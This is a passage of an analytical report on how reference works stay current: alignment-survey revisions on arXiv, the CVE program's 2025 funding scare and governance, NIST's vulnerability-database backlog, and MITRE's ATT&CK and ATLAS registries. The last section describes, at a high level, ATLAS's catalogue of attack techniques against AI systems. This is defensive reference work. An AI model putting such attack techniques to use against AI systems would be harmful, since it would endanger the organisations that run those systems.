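Outside medicine, some scholarly surveys have stayed current for much longer than the COVID-19 reviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has been online since 1995. Each entry has a named author who is responsible for revising it, and the page shows when it was first published and last substantially revised. If an author gives up, the editors can find someone else to revise or replace the entry. Old versions stay in a quarterly archive, so citations to them still work. Authors are unpaid, but the encyclopedia has permanent editors at Stanford and an endowment. University libraries contributed to the endowment even though anyone can read the encyclopedia for free.

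The *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, a free mathematics journal, relies much more on individual authors, who may revise its "dynamic surveys" in place. Stanisław Radziszowski first published his survey of small Ramsey numbers in 1994 and had revised it 17 times by 2024. Ramsey numbers concern how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Frank Ruskey and Mark Weston last revised their survey of Venn diagrams in 2005, and it is still online. Since both surveys have the same arrangement with the journal, the difference probably lies in the authors and their subjects.

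The journal *Living Reviews in Relativity*, which a Max Planck institute in Germany founded in 1998, likewise asks authors to keep their articles current. Springer took over the physics and astronomy journals in the Living Reviews series in 2015, but not those on European governance, democracy and landscape research. Keeping a review current depends on its authors' commitment and on someone's willingness to run the journal. The encyclopedia's arrangement protects best of the three against an author who stops, because its editors can reassign the work and have a lasting source of money to pay for it.

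### Surveys of AI alignment

Large surveys of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, usually have no such editor. Authors post them on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, and can post new versions at any time. Ji, Qiu and colleagues posted *AI Alignment* in October 2023. They had posted a fifth version by May 2024 but didn't post a sixth until April 2025. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues posted *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* in April 2024 and a second version that September. Casper, Davies and colleagues posted *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in July 2023 and revised it within two months.

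These revisions mostly came early, when authors are still answering comments and preparing a paper for a journal. A new version number shows that the authors changed the file, perhaps only to correct a reference, but not that they searched for new work. Three surveys are too few to estimate a rate for the field. The Shallow Review of AI safety research instead compiles a new edition each year.

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has made new surveys harder to post by requiring computer science review articles to pass peer review and be accepted at a journal or conference before submission. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced the rule. Authors must supply proof of acceptance and peer review, The Decoder reported. arXiv introduced the rule because it was receiving many surveys, a lot of them AI-generated, that it described as "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to 404 Media.

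The rule will probably discourage anyone except the original authors from updating a survey. Those authors can revise as before if moderators keep accepting new versions of surveys already on the site. But someone who wants to take over a neglected survey generally cannot replace another person's paper and would have to submit a new one, which must now pass peer review first. That delay matters more for an update than for an original survey, because most of an update's value is in being recent. Successors can still publish on their own websites or in a university archive. Stanford's library, for instance, has invited the university's computer scientists to use the Stanford Digital Repository, which issues a permanent identifier immediately. The rule may also make good surveys easier to find by reducing the number of bad ones.

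### How far the medical evidence applies to AI safety

The medical figures depend on conditions that AI safety mostly lacks. Databases tag randomised trials, and librarians have tested search filters for finding them. Heron and colleagues found other kinds of study much harder to track, because authors describe the same method in different terms and searches return more irrelevant papers. AI safety research is closer to those other kinds of study. It also has few results that a reviewer could pool into a single number, so the numerical test that Shojania and colleagues used has no direct equivalent. Their other test carries over better, since a survey of defences against prompt injection needs updating if someone breaks a defence it recommends, much as a drug review does if someone discovers a harm.

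The median of 5.5 years is probably too long for AI safety. In medicine, reviews went out of date faster where the original studies disagreed, and disagreement over methods is common in AI safety. AI developers also routinely replace their models. Medicine had a similar problem during the pandemic, when new variants of the virus changed how well some antibody treatments worked, so a correct finding about one variant could mislead doctors treating the next. The typical Cochrane COVID-19 review took five months to get from its last search to publication. A survey of AI models' weaknesses that took as long could describe models that most people had already stopped using.

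## The CVE program and its dependence on one funder

Most research survey authors update their surveys themselves, without pay. CVE has had a professional steward since 1999 and has never stopped adding entries. The steward's funding comes from a single US government contract, which was within a day of expiring in April 2025.

### Who does the work and who pays

In the late 1990s each security product had its own names for software flaws. Two MITRE employees, David Mann and Steven Christey, proposed a common list in January 1999, and MITRE published the first 321 entries that September.

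Organizations other than MITRE now assign most CVE identifiers. These numbering authorities include software suppliers, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, and each issues identifiers within its own area of responsibility. By August 2026 there were more than 530 of them, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Bodies called roots each oversee a group of numbering authorities, help new ones join and look after the quality of their records. MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, are top-level roots, which supervise the other roots.

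MITRE also operates the central service, including the website and the software through which numbering authorities publish their records. CISA pays MITRE to do this. A board advises them both. Tod Beardsley, a member since 2017, described it in an article for his employer, the security company runZero (2026). The board has 21 full members and three liaisons, many of them from US software companies. CISA holds three of the 24 seats, and no foreign government has one. MITRE makes the final decisions, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Beardsley wrote that he was "desperate for some actual board authority" to get the website updated and improve the standard of records.

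The contract covers only part of what CVE costs to run. Numbering authorities pay their own staff to assign identifiers, and Beardsley calls the program an international volunteer effort. Hundreds of organisations share this labour, much as Ostrom's farmers shared the work on their canals. One heavy user pays for the central operation, as in Olson's "privileged" group. If that user stopped paying, the volunteers would remain but would have no common place to publish.

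### Why one identifier is worth more than several

Suppose a hospital's scanning software finds a flaw in its email server. If the scanner, the supplier's repair notice and a government warning all give the same CVE code, the hospital's systems can match them automatically. If each uses a different numbering scheme, someone has to maintain tables to translate between them. With one table for each pair, three schemes need three tables and six need 15. Publishers could reduce the six-scheme total to five tables by choosing one scheme as the common one and translating the others into it, but that scheme would then serve the same purpose as CVE.

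Translation between schemes also fails when they divide flaws differently. CVE gives flaws separate entries if they can be repaired separately, so it may list three where another scheme might list one. A hospital that had repaired one of the three could not tell from the other scheme's code whether it was safe.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared CVE to the Dewey Decimal System that libraries use to classify books. In a post quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025), she wrote that without it, "no one knows if they're talking about the same problem". Matt Tait of the security firm Corellium told the same site that without CVE, companies would have to watch many more sources for news of flaws. He expected them to misjudge which software updates to install first more often, and so stay open to attack for longer.

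An identifier becomes more useful with each organisation that uses it. A new scheme is of little use until suppliers, scanner makers and governments adopt it, even if it is better run than MITRE's. This protects CVE from rivals, but it also leaves users without a ready replacement if the funder withdraws.

### The letter of 15 April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, wrote to the board that the "current contracting pathway" for CVE and several related programs would expire the next day. He expected that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, critical infrastructure, makers of security tools and teams responding to attacks, but said the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role. The letter leaked almost at once. In *CVE Marches On*, Beardsley (2025) recalls hearing about it in about a dozen group chats before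 seeing his own copy.

MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the CVE website would stay up but that nobody would add new entries after 16 April. The website would eventually have gone offline too, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*, leaving past entries available on GitHub. The existing entries were in little danger because there were many copies, but Tait expected the list to "rapidly fall out of date and stop being useful" without new ones.

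At the time, a CISA spokesperson told the news site ITPro, in a statement that the security company ThreatDown reproduced, that the contract "will lapse after April 16th" and that the agency was "urgently working to mitigate impact". Late that night CISA extended the contract by 11 months, using an option it already contained. A spokesperson confirmed the extension the next morning in Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*.

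The contract was worth $57.8 million and expired on 16 April 2025, with an option for CISA to extend it to 16 March 2026, according to federal documents cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). KrebsOnSecurity, using a government spending website, put the previous year's award at about $40 million. The two figures may cover different periods. Neither can be taken as the cost of CVE alone, because Barsoum's letter shows that the same arrangement paid for other MITRE programs.

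### Shortage of money or a paperwork delay

A week later CISA disputed the press accounts. Hartman, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, wrote in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue", and that CISA had resolved it before the contract lapsed. A CISA official later told reporters that a broad internal review of contracts had briefly delayed the renewal.

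The unused option supports this account, because CISA did not have to negotiate a new agreement or find a new contractor, and it acted within hours once the letter was public. Other evidence suggests that money was a cause. Barsoum's announcement of the rescue referred to "incremental funding", which suggests that someone had to find the money. CISA was expecting large cuts at the time, and two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the agency had already terminated several other contracts or let them lapse. Pete Allor, a board member who helped to found a proposed successor to the program, later told CSO Online that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money in CISA's budget.

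Both accounts could be true, since an agency reviewing its contracts to save money may delay a renewal it can afford. Outsiders cannot determine the cause without seeing the correspondence between CISA and MITRE. The cause made little difference to anyone who relied on CVE, because either a lack of funds or an unsigned renewal would have stopped new entries on the same day.

The episode shows that a registry with trained staff, a large network of contributors and no serious rival can still be at risk of stopping, with a day's public warning, because one contract renewal is unsigned. CVE's history isn't enough to work out how often this happens. CISA cites more than 26 years without a lapse, but that record leaves out near misses. Several people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in limbo until the last minute, and the public learned of the 2025 case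 only through a leak. There are also no figures here for other registries that depend on one government contract.

Six weeks later, the board still had unanswered questions about funding and governance. At a meeting on 28 May, members agreed to collect them in a shared document and send it to the member who represented CISA, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025). The numbering authorities' forum had named stable funding as a top concern and scheduled a question-and-answer session about it.

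### The alternatives

On 16 April, before most people knew of the extension, some board members announced a non-profit called the CVE Foundation. They wrote that board members had long worried about the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource that depended on one government. The foundation would keep the existing identifiers but change who paid for and governed them. Its website was less than a day old and contained only the press release, which did not specify where the money would come from.

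Large software companies could fill that gap, but each has reason to let the others pay. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, later issued a statement warning of the risk of relying on a single funder and urging other governments to help fund and run CVE. The companies offered no money of their own in the statement, although many software suppliers contribute labour as numbering authorities.

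The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg took a different approach with GCVE, a decentralised numbering system that it launched within a day of the scare, according to The Stack. Each organisation that joins receives its own number and issues identifiers under it, without depending on a central body for codes. The center reserved the number zero for CVE, so every existing CVE code already has a GCVE equivalent. The end of any single contract cannot stop the numbering, though each participant still has to pay for its own upkeep.

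ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, unveiled a European vulnerability database at about the same time. The project predated the crisis, although news reports often presented it as a response. CERT-EU's *CVE*, a blog post from the team that protects EU institutions from cyberattacks, traces the project to a European directive that came into force in January 2023. The directive required such a database, so the European database has a legal basis that CVE lacks.

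Critics of these projects fear that several schemes would bring back the confusion that CVE ended. A second database can avoid this by using the same identifiers as CVE, even if it describes the flaws differently. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who runs ENISA's vulnerability services, said in August 2026 that the European database relies on CVE identifiers and does not compete with them.

This reply works better for ENISA's database than for GCVE. The reserved zero handles old flaws, but two organisations can still discover the same new flaw independently and number it twice, once through CVE and once through GCVE. Someone then has to notice that the two entries describe the same flaw and link them. A compatible format only makes the link easier to record.

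A change in European law could cause a more serious split. CSO Online reported discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. Companies that sell in both Europe and the United States might then need two identifiers for every flaw.

However, GCVE can only work as a backup if suppliers adopt it before CVE stops. Otherwise, their tools will not be able to read its identifiers. Adopting it early means taking on some of the burden of running two schemes to guard against a failure that may never happen. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, took a simpler precaution in 2025 by reserving blocks of CVE identifiers in advance. That would have let it keep numbering flaws temporarily in the format everyone already used.

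Organisations did not abandon CVE. Hartman counted 453 numbering authorities in April 2025, and the network grew by about a sixth over the next 16 months. ENISA became a root in November 2025 and has begun to bring European organisations under its supervision. About a fifth of numbering authorities are European, and Carvalho wants ENISA to become a top-level root, like CISA and MITRE. He described a future in which bodies in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere oversee the authorities near them. That would spread supervision among more bodies but would not by itself pay for the central service that MITRE runs under the US contract.

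### A contract that the board cannot read

The 11-month extension was due to end in March 2026, and people who followed the program expected another crisis. At a CVE Board meeting on 21 January, members heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that date (CVE Board minutes, 2026). One member also asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, but the secretariat, which MITRE staffs, said it could not provide the contract.

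CSO Online reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources told the outlet that CVE appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor said CISA used to pay for CVE out of "anything that's left over", but that now "it will be funded". His view carries some weight because he co-founded the CVE Foundation, whose case depended on CISA being an unreliable payer. The better outlook also led the foundation to rethink its plans.

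But Allor was describing the agreement as he understood it, and neither organisation had released its text. An anonymous source close to the program called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number". MITRE refused the board member's repeated requests, citing legal protections, and a separate request under the US Freedom of Information Act had gone unanswered. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the program was "fully funded" but didn't give an amount or an end date.

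Without the end date and terms, users cannot prepare for the next renewal or tell what MITRE has promised to do, such as how quickly it must publish a record or correct a mistake. The CVE board, the program's closest equivalent to the monitors in Ostrom's long-lasting groups, cannot read the agreement it would need to check performance. Allor made a similar complaint, arguing that if CISA and MITRE say they are serving the public good, they should say how they measure it.

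### The attempt to write CVE into law

*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, had submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give CVE a legal basis. Congress has passed that bill every year since 1961. A law would stay in force until Congress changed it, whereas a contract can end when an official decides not to renew it.

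Beardsley went through the text for runZero. It would have made the following changes.

| Subject | Arrangement in mid-2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | MITRE operates CVE and CISA sponsors it | CISA holds operating authority by law |
| Board | 24 seats, mainly advisory; CISA appoints nobody | At most 15 members, who set policy; CISA's director appoints the rotating members and can remove them only for specific causes |
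| Foreign governments | No seats | Eligible for rotating seats |
| Money | CISA pays year to year | Funds stay available until spent; CISA may accept voluntary foreign contributions |
| Planning | Separate efforts by CISA and NIST | A joint ten-year plan for CVE and the National Vulnerability Database |

The funding change would matter most in a repeat of April 2025. Most federal budgets expire at the end of the financial year, but funds that stay available until spent could carry the program through a late renewal. The amendment would not provide any money, so Congress would still have to approve the funds and CISA would have to sign a contract with whoever did the work.

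Beardsley saw much to like, including real powers for the board, even though he thought he might lose his own seat. He also worried that an explicit role for the US government could prompt other countries to set up their own schemes and undo 25 years of work on a common one. But he said that foreign scientists cooperate happily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. That may not reassure some Europeans who, according to CSO Online's anonymous source, do not want to send their technical data directly to anything the US government funds.

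CISA wanted the law to recognize the program without detailing how to run it. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's work on vulnerability response, said at the Black Hat security conference in August that it would be "very helpful" to define the program's importance in law, but that it could be restrictive to "overdefine how to execute the thing". Her example was a pilot that would let selected AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their own models find. Because of the pilot, the program might need AI specialists among its leaders, and a law that fixed who could sit on its boards might prevent that. Board members had raised a similar objection to an earlier draft from Congress in January, and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted the program about it. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) examines Gold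 Eagle, an AI-powered clearing house for flaws that the US government is also setting up.

CISA has an obvious interest in keeping its discretion, but the objection has some merit. MITRE and its partners have changed CVE a great deal since 1999, most of all by letting hundreds of other organisations assign identifiers, and a detailed law from the early years might have prevented that. Congress could address the objection by setting the funding and the duty to publish the contract in law, while leaving the board's membership to the program's rules.

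The amendment never reached a vote. According to Beardsley, it was on the first list of amendments that the House Rules Committee cleared for debate. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* records that the House rejected the terms of that debate by 224 votes to 198 on 30 June. A second set of terms on 21 July allowed 320 amendments, but Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the CVE proposal. The House then passed the defence bill, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The Senate's draft did not mention CVE, and Democrats held up that bill in a dispute over Iran, according to The Record. With the proposal in neither chamber's bill, CVE still depended on a contract.

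### The "Quality Era" paper

In September 2025 CISA published a "vision" for CVE in which it called the program a public good and promised, among other things, to consider more varied sources of funding. A year later, with the immediate worry about money gone, it turned to the records themselves and published *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*. Numbering authorities had by then published more than 67,000 entries in 2026, and CISA argued that a program built for growth now had to concentrate on reliable data.

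The framework divides quality into four parts: how the program governs itself, how widely organisations take part, how well its technical systems work, and what the records contain. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists some of the measures CISA suggested, including the share of records that meet defined criteria, how often a record needs correcting after publication, and how quickly the program makes governance decisions. CISA called these potential measures and set no targets or deadlines for them.

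Specialists welcomed the paper's aims but doubted that it would achieve them. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's head of security research, said that CISA could already calculate many of the suggested measures but did not publish the results (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without current figures to compare against, nobody outside the program will be able to tell whether its records improve. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in a Quality Era when he could see the improvement in the data.

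Tom Alrich complained more specifically that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable code for the affected software. A person can work out which product such a record describes, but a scanner cannot reliably match it to the programs on a hospital's computers, so much of the benefit of a shared identifier is lost. Alrich leads an OWASP group that is developing one kind of product code, so he has a stake in the remedy.

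Starks also reported that some experts had questioned whether CISA should remain CVE's steward, given its budget cuts. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) reported that the agency had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, by June 2025. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Cerkovnik, who announced her own departure in October 2026, would start a new job in November. CISA can appoint a successor, whereas no one could appoint one for Marlow's abandoned entry. But the successor will have to learn the program while its numbering authorities handle more flaws than ever before.

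## The National Vulnerability Database: more entries than staff can process

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) since 2005. When a numbering authority publishes a CVE entry, software copies it into the NVD within about an hour. NIST analysts then add details such as how serious the flaw is and which products have it, a step NIST calls enrichment. The analysts fell behind in February 2024, and the backlog kept growing even after NIST had found more money and trained a full team.

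### What enrichment adds

Enrichment consists of four tasks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Analysts give the flaw a severity score, classify its cause, collect links to relevant documents, and write a machine-readable statement of the affected products and versions. The product names come from a dictionary that only NIST maintains.

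Scanners that rely on NVD data need the product statement to match a flaw to the software on a hospital's computers. Suppose a supplier discloses a flaw in versions 4.0 to 4.3 of an email server, and the hospital runs version 4.2. If the statement is missing, the scanner may report nothing, just as it would if the server had no known flaws.

Product statements take up most of the analysts' time, especially when a product is not yet in the dictionary. Even large suppliers have trouble with the format, so analysts have to redo the suppliers' statements. CISA started its own enrichment program in May 2024 but stopped writing product statements that December, partly because they took so long. That left NIST as the only government source of product statements.

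### How the backlog began

NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment, under a contract reserved for small businesses. A larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the contractor could not compete for the renewal, but they had no replacement when the contract lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. CISA, which had provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the NVD's funding, had also stopped contributing. NIST awarded a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

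The inspectors blamed NIST's management, finding that it had no strategic plan for the NVD and that the official in charge had been unwilling to ask for more money. NIST accepted all six recommendations, but its lawyers called the report unfair. They said the division had asked for money and received one-off sums of about $2.3 million for 2024 and $2 million for 2025, while NIST's laboratory budget was shrinking. They also pointed to the spread of AI and the growing number of reported flaws. That growth helps explain why the NVD never caught up, but it can't explain why enrichment nearly stopped in a single month.

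About 13,000 entries were waiting at the start of June 2024, and NIST had promised to clear them by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that meeting that deadline would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month. They estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed 5,300, and NIST had not exceeded 5,000 in any month they examined. By November the backlog had passed 20,000, and NIST was calling its earlier estimate "optimistic", as Gooding (2024) reported in *NVD Backlog Tops 20,000 CVEs Awaiting Analysis as NIST Prepares System Updates*.

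Users had trouble following the backlog. From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's public dashboard gave wrong figures for two of its status categories. By the end of that year, NIST's latest public update on it was more than nine months old. The inspectors surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD, and 75% of those who replied said they now relied on it less. That group was likely to be critical, but 80% still agreed that the NVD offered unique data.

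### Record output and a growing backlog

NIST (2026) reported that it enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST still fell behind.

The change in a backlog over a year is the number of entries received minus the number processed. The researcher Jerry Gamblin used NVD and CVE data to count 48,185 new entries in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). The sum for 2025 is therefore:

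48,185 received − 42,000 processed ≈ 6,200 added to the backlog

The inspectors put the backlog at over 27,000 entries at the end of 2025. Subtracting that year's increase of 6,200 gives about 21,000 at the start of 2025, which fits Gooding's figure for November 2024.

In the first three months of 2026, submissions ran nearly a third above the same period in 2025. If they stayed a third higher all year and output did not change, the sum would be:

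64,200 received − 42,000 processed = 22,200 added to the backlog

The backlog would reach about 49,000 entries by the end of the year. Submissions would have risen by only a third, but the backlog would be growing more than three times as fast because every extra entry would add to it. To keep the backlog from growing, NIST would have had to enrich 53% more entries than in its record year.

Some of the shortfall was avoidable. NIST and CISA used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 enrichment tasks between May 2024 and December 2025. The inspectors estimated that this duplication cost NIST about $200,000. Until March 2025, NIST would not use CISA's data because its software would have presented CISA's work as NIST's own.

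NIST also had its analysts answer emails and work on other programs, which probably reduced enrichment more than the duplication did. At the inspectors' estimated rate of 5,300 entries a month, the team would have processed about 63,600 in 2025, enough to handle that year's entries and clear most of the backlog. But the NVD never reached that rate, so the estimate may be too high.

### The rules of April 2026

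On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up trying to enrich every entry. It had received a draft of the inspectors' report about two weeks earlier, and several of the changes matched their recommendations. The NVD still lists every CVE entry, but NIST now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used, which NIST aims to enrich within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026)
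- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers, network protection and backup software, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*

NIST has often taken longer than the one-day target allows. The inspectors checked 226 flaws that CISA had added to its catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025, and found that 34% of them had each taken NIST more than one weekday to enrich.

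NIST labels all other entries "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry, which it will do "as resources allow". NIST also moved every backlog entry from before 1 March 2026 into this category, with no date for returning to them. Its analysts used to recheck every enriched entry that someone later modified, but they now do so only if they know the change materially affects the details they added.

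NIST has also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. It had adopted this approach informally in June 2025, but its analysts continued to duplicate some scores. The inspectors estimated that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. To test how much scores depend on the scorer, they had pairs of their own specialists assess 69 flaws independently, and the two assessments matched exactly for only eight.

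The inspectors took this variation as a reason not to pay for a second score, but it also supports NIST's old practice. When scores depend so much on the scorer, users who compare flaws from hundreds of suppliers benefit from having one trained team score them all. NIST made a similar argument and said that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. The test did not measure how consistent those analysts were.

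*Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) examines the 13,441 entries published between 15 April and 15 June, excluding rejected ones. Bos's company sells enrichment, so it gains if users think the NVD is inadequate. NIST gave priority to 8,342 entries (62%) and left 5,099 unscheduled. Its analysts had finished 6,759 of the priority entries, and 1,583 were still waiting, though some of those had only just arrived. The median wait for analysis fell from more than ten days in January to less than two in June, but that median covers only finished entries, so it understates the delay.

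### Past 100,000 entries

Forecasts for 2026 were too low. The inspectors expected more than 60,000 entries, and in June FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast around 66,000. By mid-November there were around 100,000, according to two counts in Cornelißen (2026), *100.000 CVEs*.

| Who counted | Period | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| CVE.ICU | All of 2025 | 48,150 |
| Gamblin | All of 2025 | 48,185 |
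| FIRST | All of 2025 | 49,972 |
| Google | January 2026 | 5,045 |
| Google | August 2026 | 10,740 |
| VulnCheck | 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 |
| CVE.ICU | 1 January to 14 November 2026 | 97,664 |

The two November counts differ by about 2,600, but both are more than double CVE.ICU's total for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that people searching for flaws with AI were driving "a majority of what we're seeing". But some of the growth comes from old flaws, which VulnCheck and GitHub had both been adding to the record, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

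If NIST had kept trying to enrich everything at its 2025 pace, the entries VulnCheck counted would have added at least 58,000 to the backlog by mid-November. Even under the new rules, more entries may qualify for priority than NIST can process. If 62% of August's entries qualified, as in Bos's sample, about 6,700 priority entries arrived that month, well above the most NIST had processed in any month up to the end of 2025. Analysts may work faster now that they calculate fewer scores, and NIST has begun using a new software tool. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernising the database.

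### Triage or defeat

Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, supported both readings of the April rules when he presented them at a security conference. "We want to focus on the ones that are important," he said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). He also admitted that, with NIST's current methods, "this is just something we can't keep up with". Help Net Security based its headline on the second reading.

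The argument for triage is that most entries would never have helped anyone stop an attack, since VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4% of reported flaws. Others who handle security reports are making similar choices. In October the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. People must now report those in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them.

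But nobody knows in advance which flaws will make up the 1.4%. A flaw in a product that is neither "critical" nor in federal use gets priority only after CISA confirms that attackers are using it. The delay also matters more now, because the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

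Letting users request enrichment by email is a weak safeguard, because they have to know about a flaw before they can ask, and many rely on their scanners to learn of flaws. Until NIST enriches an entry, users have only the details that the numbering authority supplied. *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (Underhill, 2026) notes that these details vary in quality and depth.

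The April rules are reasonable triage for new entries, because NIST could not enrich everything at its existing pace and it published its criteria for choosing. Its treatment of the old backlog is better described as defeat, since it relabelled more than 27,000 entries without enriching them. The new label is still an improvement on leaving them marked as awaiting analysis, because users can now see that they shouldn't wait.

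When a list has more candidate entries than its maintainers can process, they have to choose between covering everything briefly and describing fewer entries well. The NVD now does both, with a basic entry for every flaw and full details for some. People who maintain lists of open problems face the same choice. Readers of a broad collection such as OpenFrontiers are less likely to miss a problem than readers of a narrow one such as Epoch AI's, but they more often have to check whether someone has already solved a listed problem.

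## MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS: one organisation as editor

NIST has struggled to keep up partly because the National Vulnerability Database needs a new entry for every flaw that anyone reports. MITRE's ATT&CK registry lists methods of attack instead, and it grows much more slowly. Between April and October 2026, the part that covers company networks gained five techniques and four sub-techniques. One organisation can edit a list that grows this slowly, and MITRE decides what goes into both ATT&CK and ATLAS, its companion registry of attacks on AI systems.

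### How the two registries work

ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve during a break-in, such as stealing passwords or moving from one computer to the next. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. MITRE also catalogues the attackers and tools that researchers have seen using these methods. In the October 2026 edition, MITRE lists 182 groups, 61 campaigns and 971 pieces of software. The newly added campaigns include attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

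Security teams label their alarms with ATT&CK codes so that they can see which techniques they would catch and which they would miss.

ATLAS has the same three levels. When its website opened in June 2021, it had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). Its own tactics include "AI Model Access", which covers the ways an attacker can get to a model.

One of the oldest entries in ATLAS is "Search Open Technical Databases", in which an attacker reads an organisation's published research to learn how it uses AI. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), gives the entry a permanent code, a description, the dates when MITRE created and last changed it, and the code of the matching ATT&CK technique. The entry's sub-techniques cover journals, preprint sites and technical blogs. Each technique and sub-technique in ATLAS has a maturity label, which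 MITRE introduced in September 2025.

| Label | Evidence required | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has made the technique work in a research or academic setting | Searching journals and conference proceedings |
| Demonstrated | A demonstration, or an exercise by testers playing the attacker, has shown that it works on a realistic AI system | Searching preprint sites |
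| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident against an AI system | Acquiring publicly available AI models, data or software |

A label reflects the strength of the evidence for an attack, which may not match how common the attack is. An attacker who reads a conference paper leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so that sub-technique could stay "feasible" however many attackers use it. A technique's label can also overstate the evidence for its sub-techniques. For example, MITRE rates the acquisition of public AI material as "realized", but the sub-technique for data sets only as "demonstrated".

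### The release record

MITRE has published a new version of ATT&CK every April and October since October 2020, 13 in all. The timing varied more before then. MITRE's *Version History* shows that the longest interval between numbered versions was just over eight months, from October 2019 to July 2020.

ATLAS has been updated less regularly. In the table below, the months up to October 2025 come from MITRE's list of updates. The later months come from data files, a MITRE blog post and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log.

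| Year | Months with an ATLAS release |
|---|---|
| 2021 | June, July, October |
| 2022 | March, July, October |
| 2023 | January, February, April, October |
| 2024 | January, March, October |
| 2025 | March, April, August, September, October, November |
| 2026 | At least February, April, May and July |

Up to October 2025, listed ATLAS releases were about three months apart on average. The longest gap was seven months, from March to October 2024, and the next longest was six, from April to October 2023. Such gaps can delay the release of finished work. MITRE created its ATLAS entry for the tactic "Command and Control" on 11 April 2024, after the March release, so it could not have appeared in a listed release before October.

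ATLAS grew slowly at first and then quickly.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 101 | 77 | 57, by an outside count |

All the figures except the last come from MITRE's files and release notes. The last, 57 case studies in August, comes from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) by EC-Council, a company that trains and certifies security staff. EC-Council also gives a total of 170 techniques, which doesn't match MITRE's July total of 178 techniques and sub-techniques, so its figures may come from an earlier release. ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first 51 months, about 0.7 a month, and 35 in the next ten months, or 3.5 a month.

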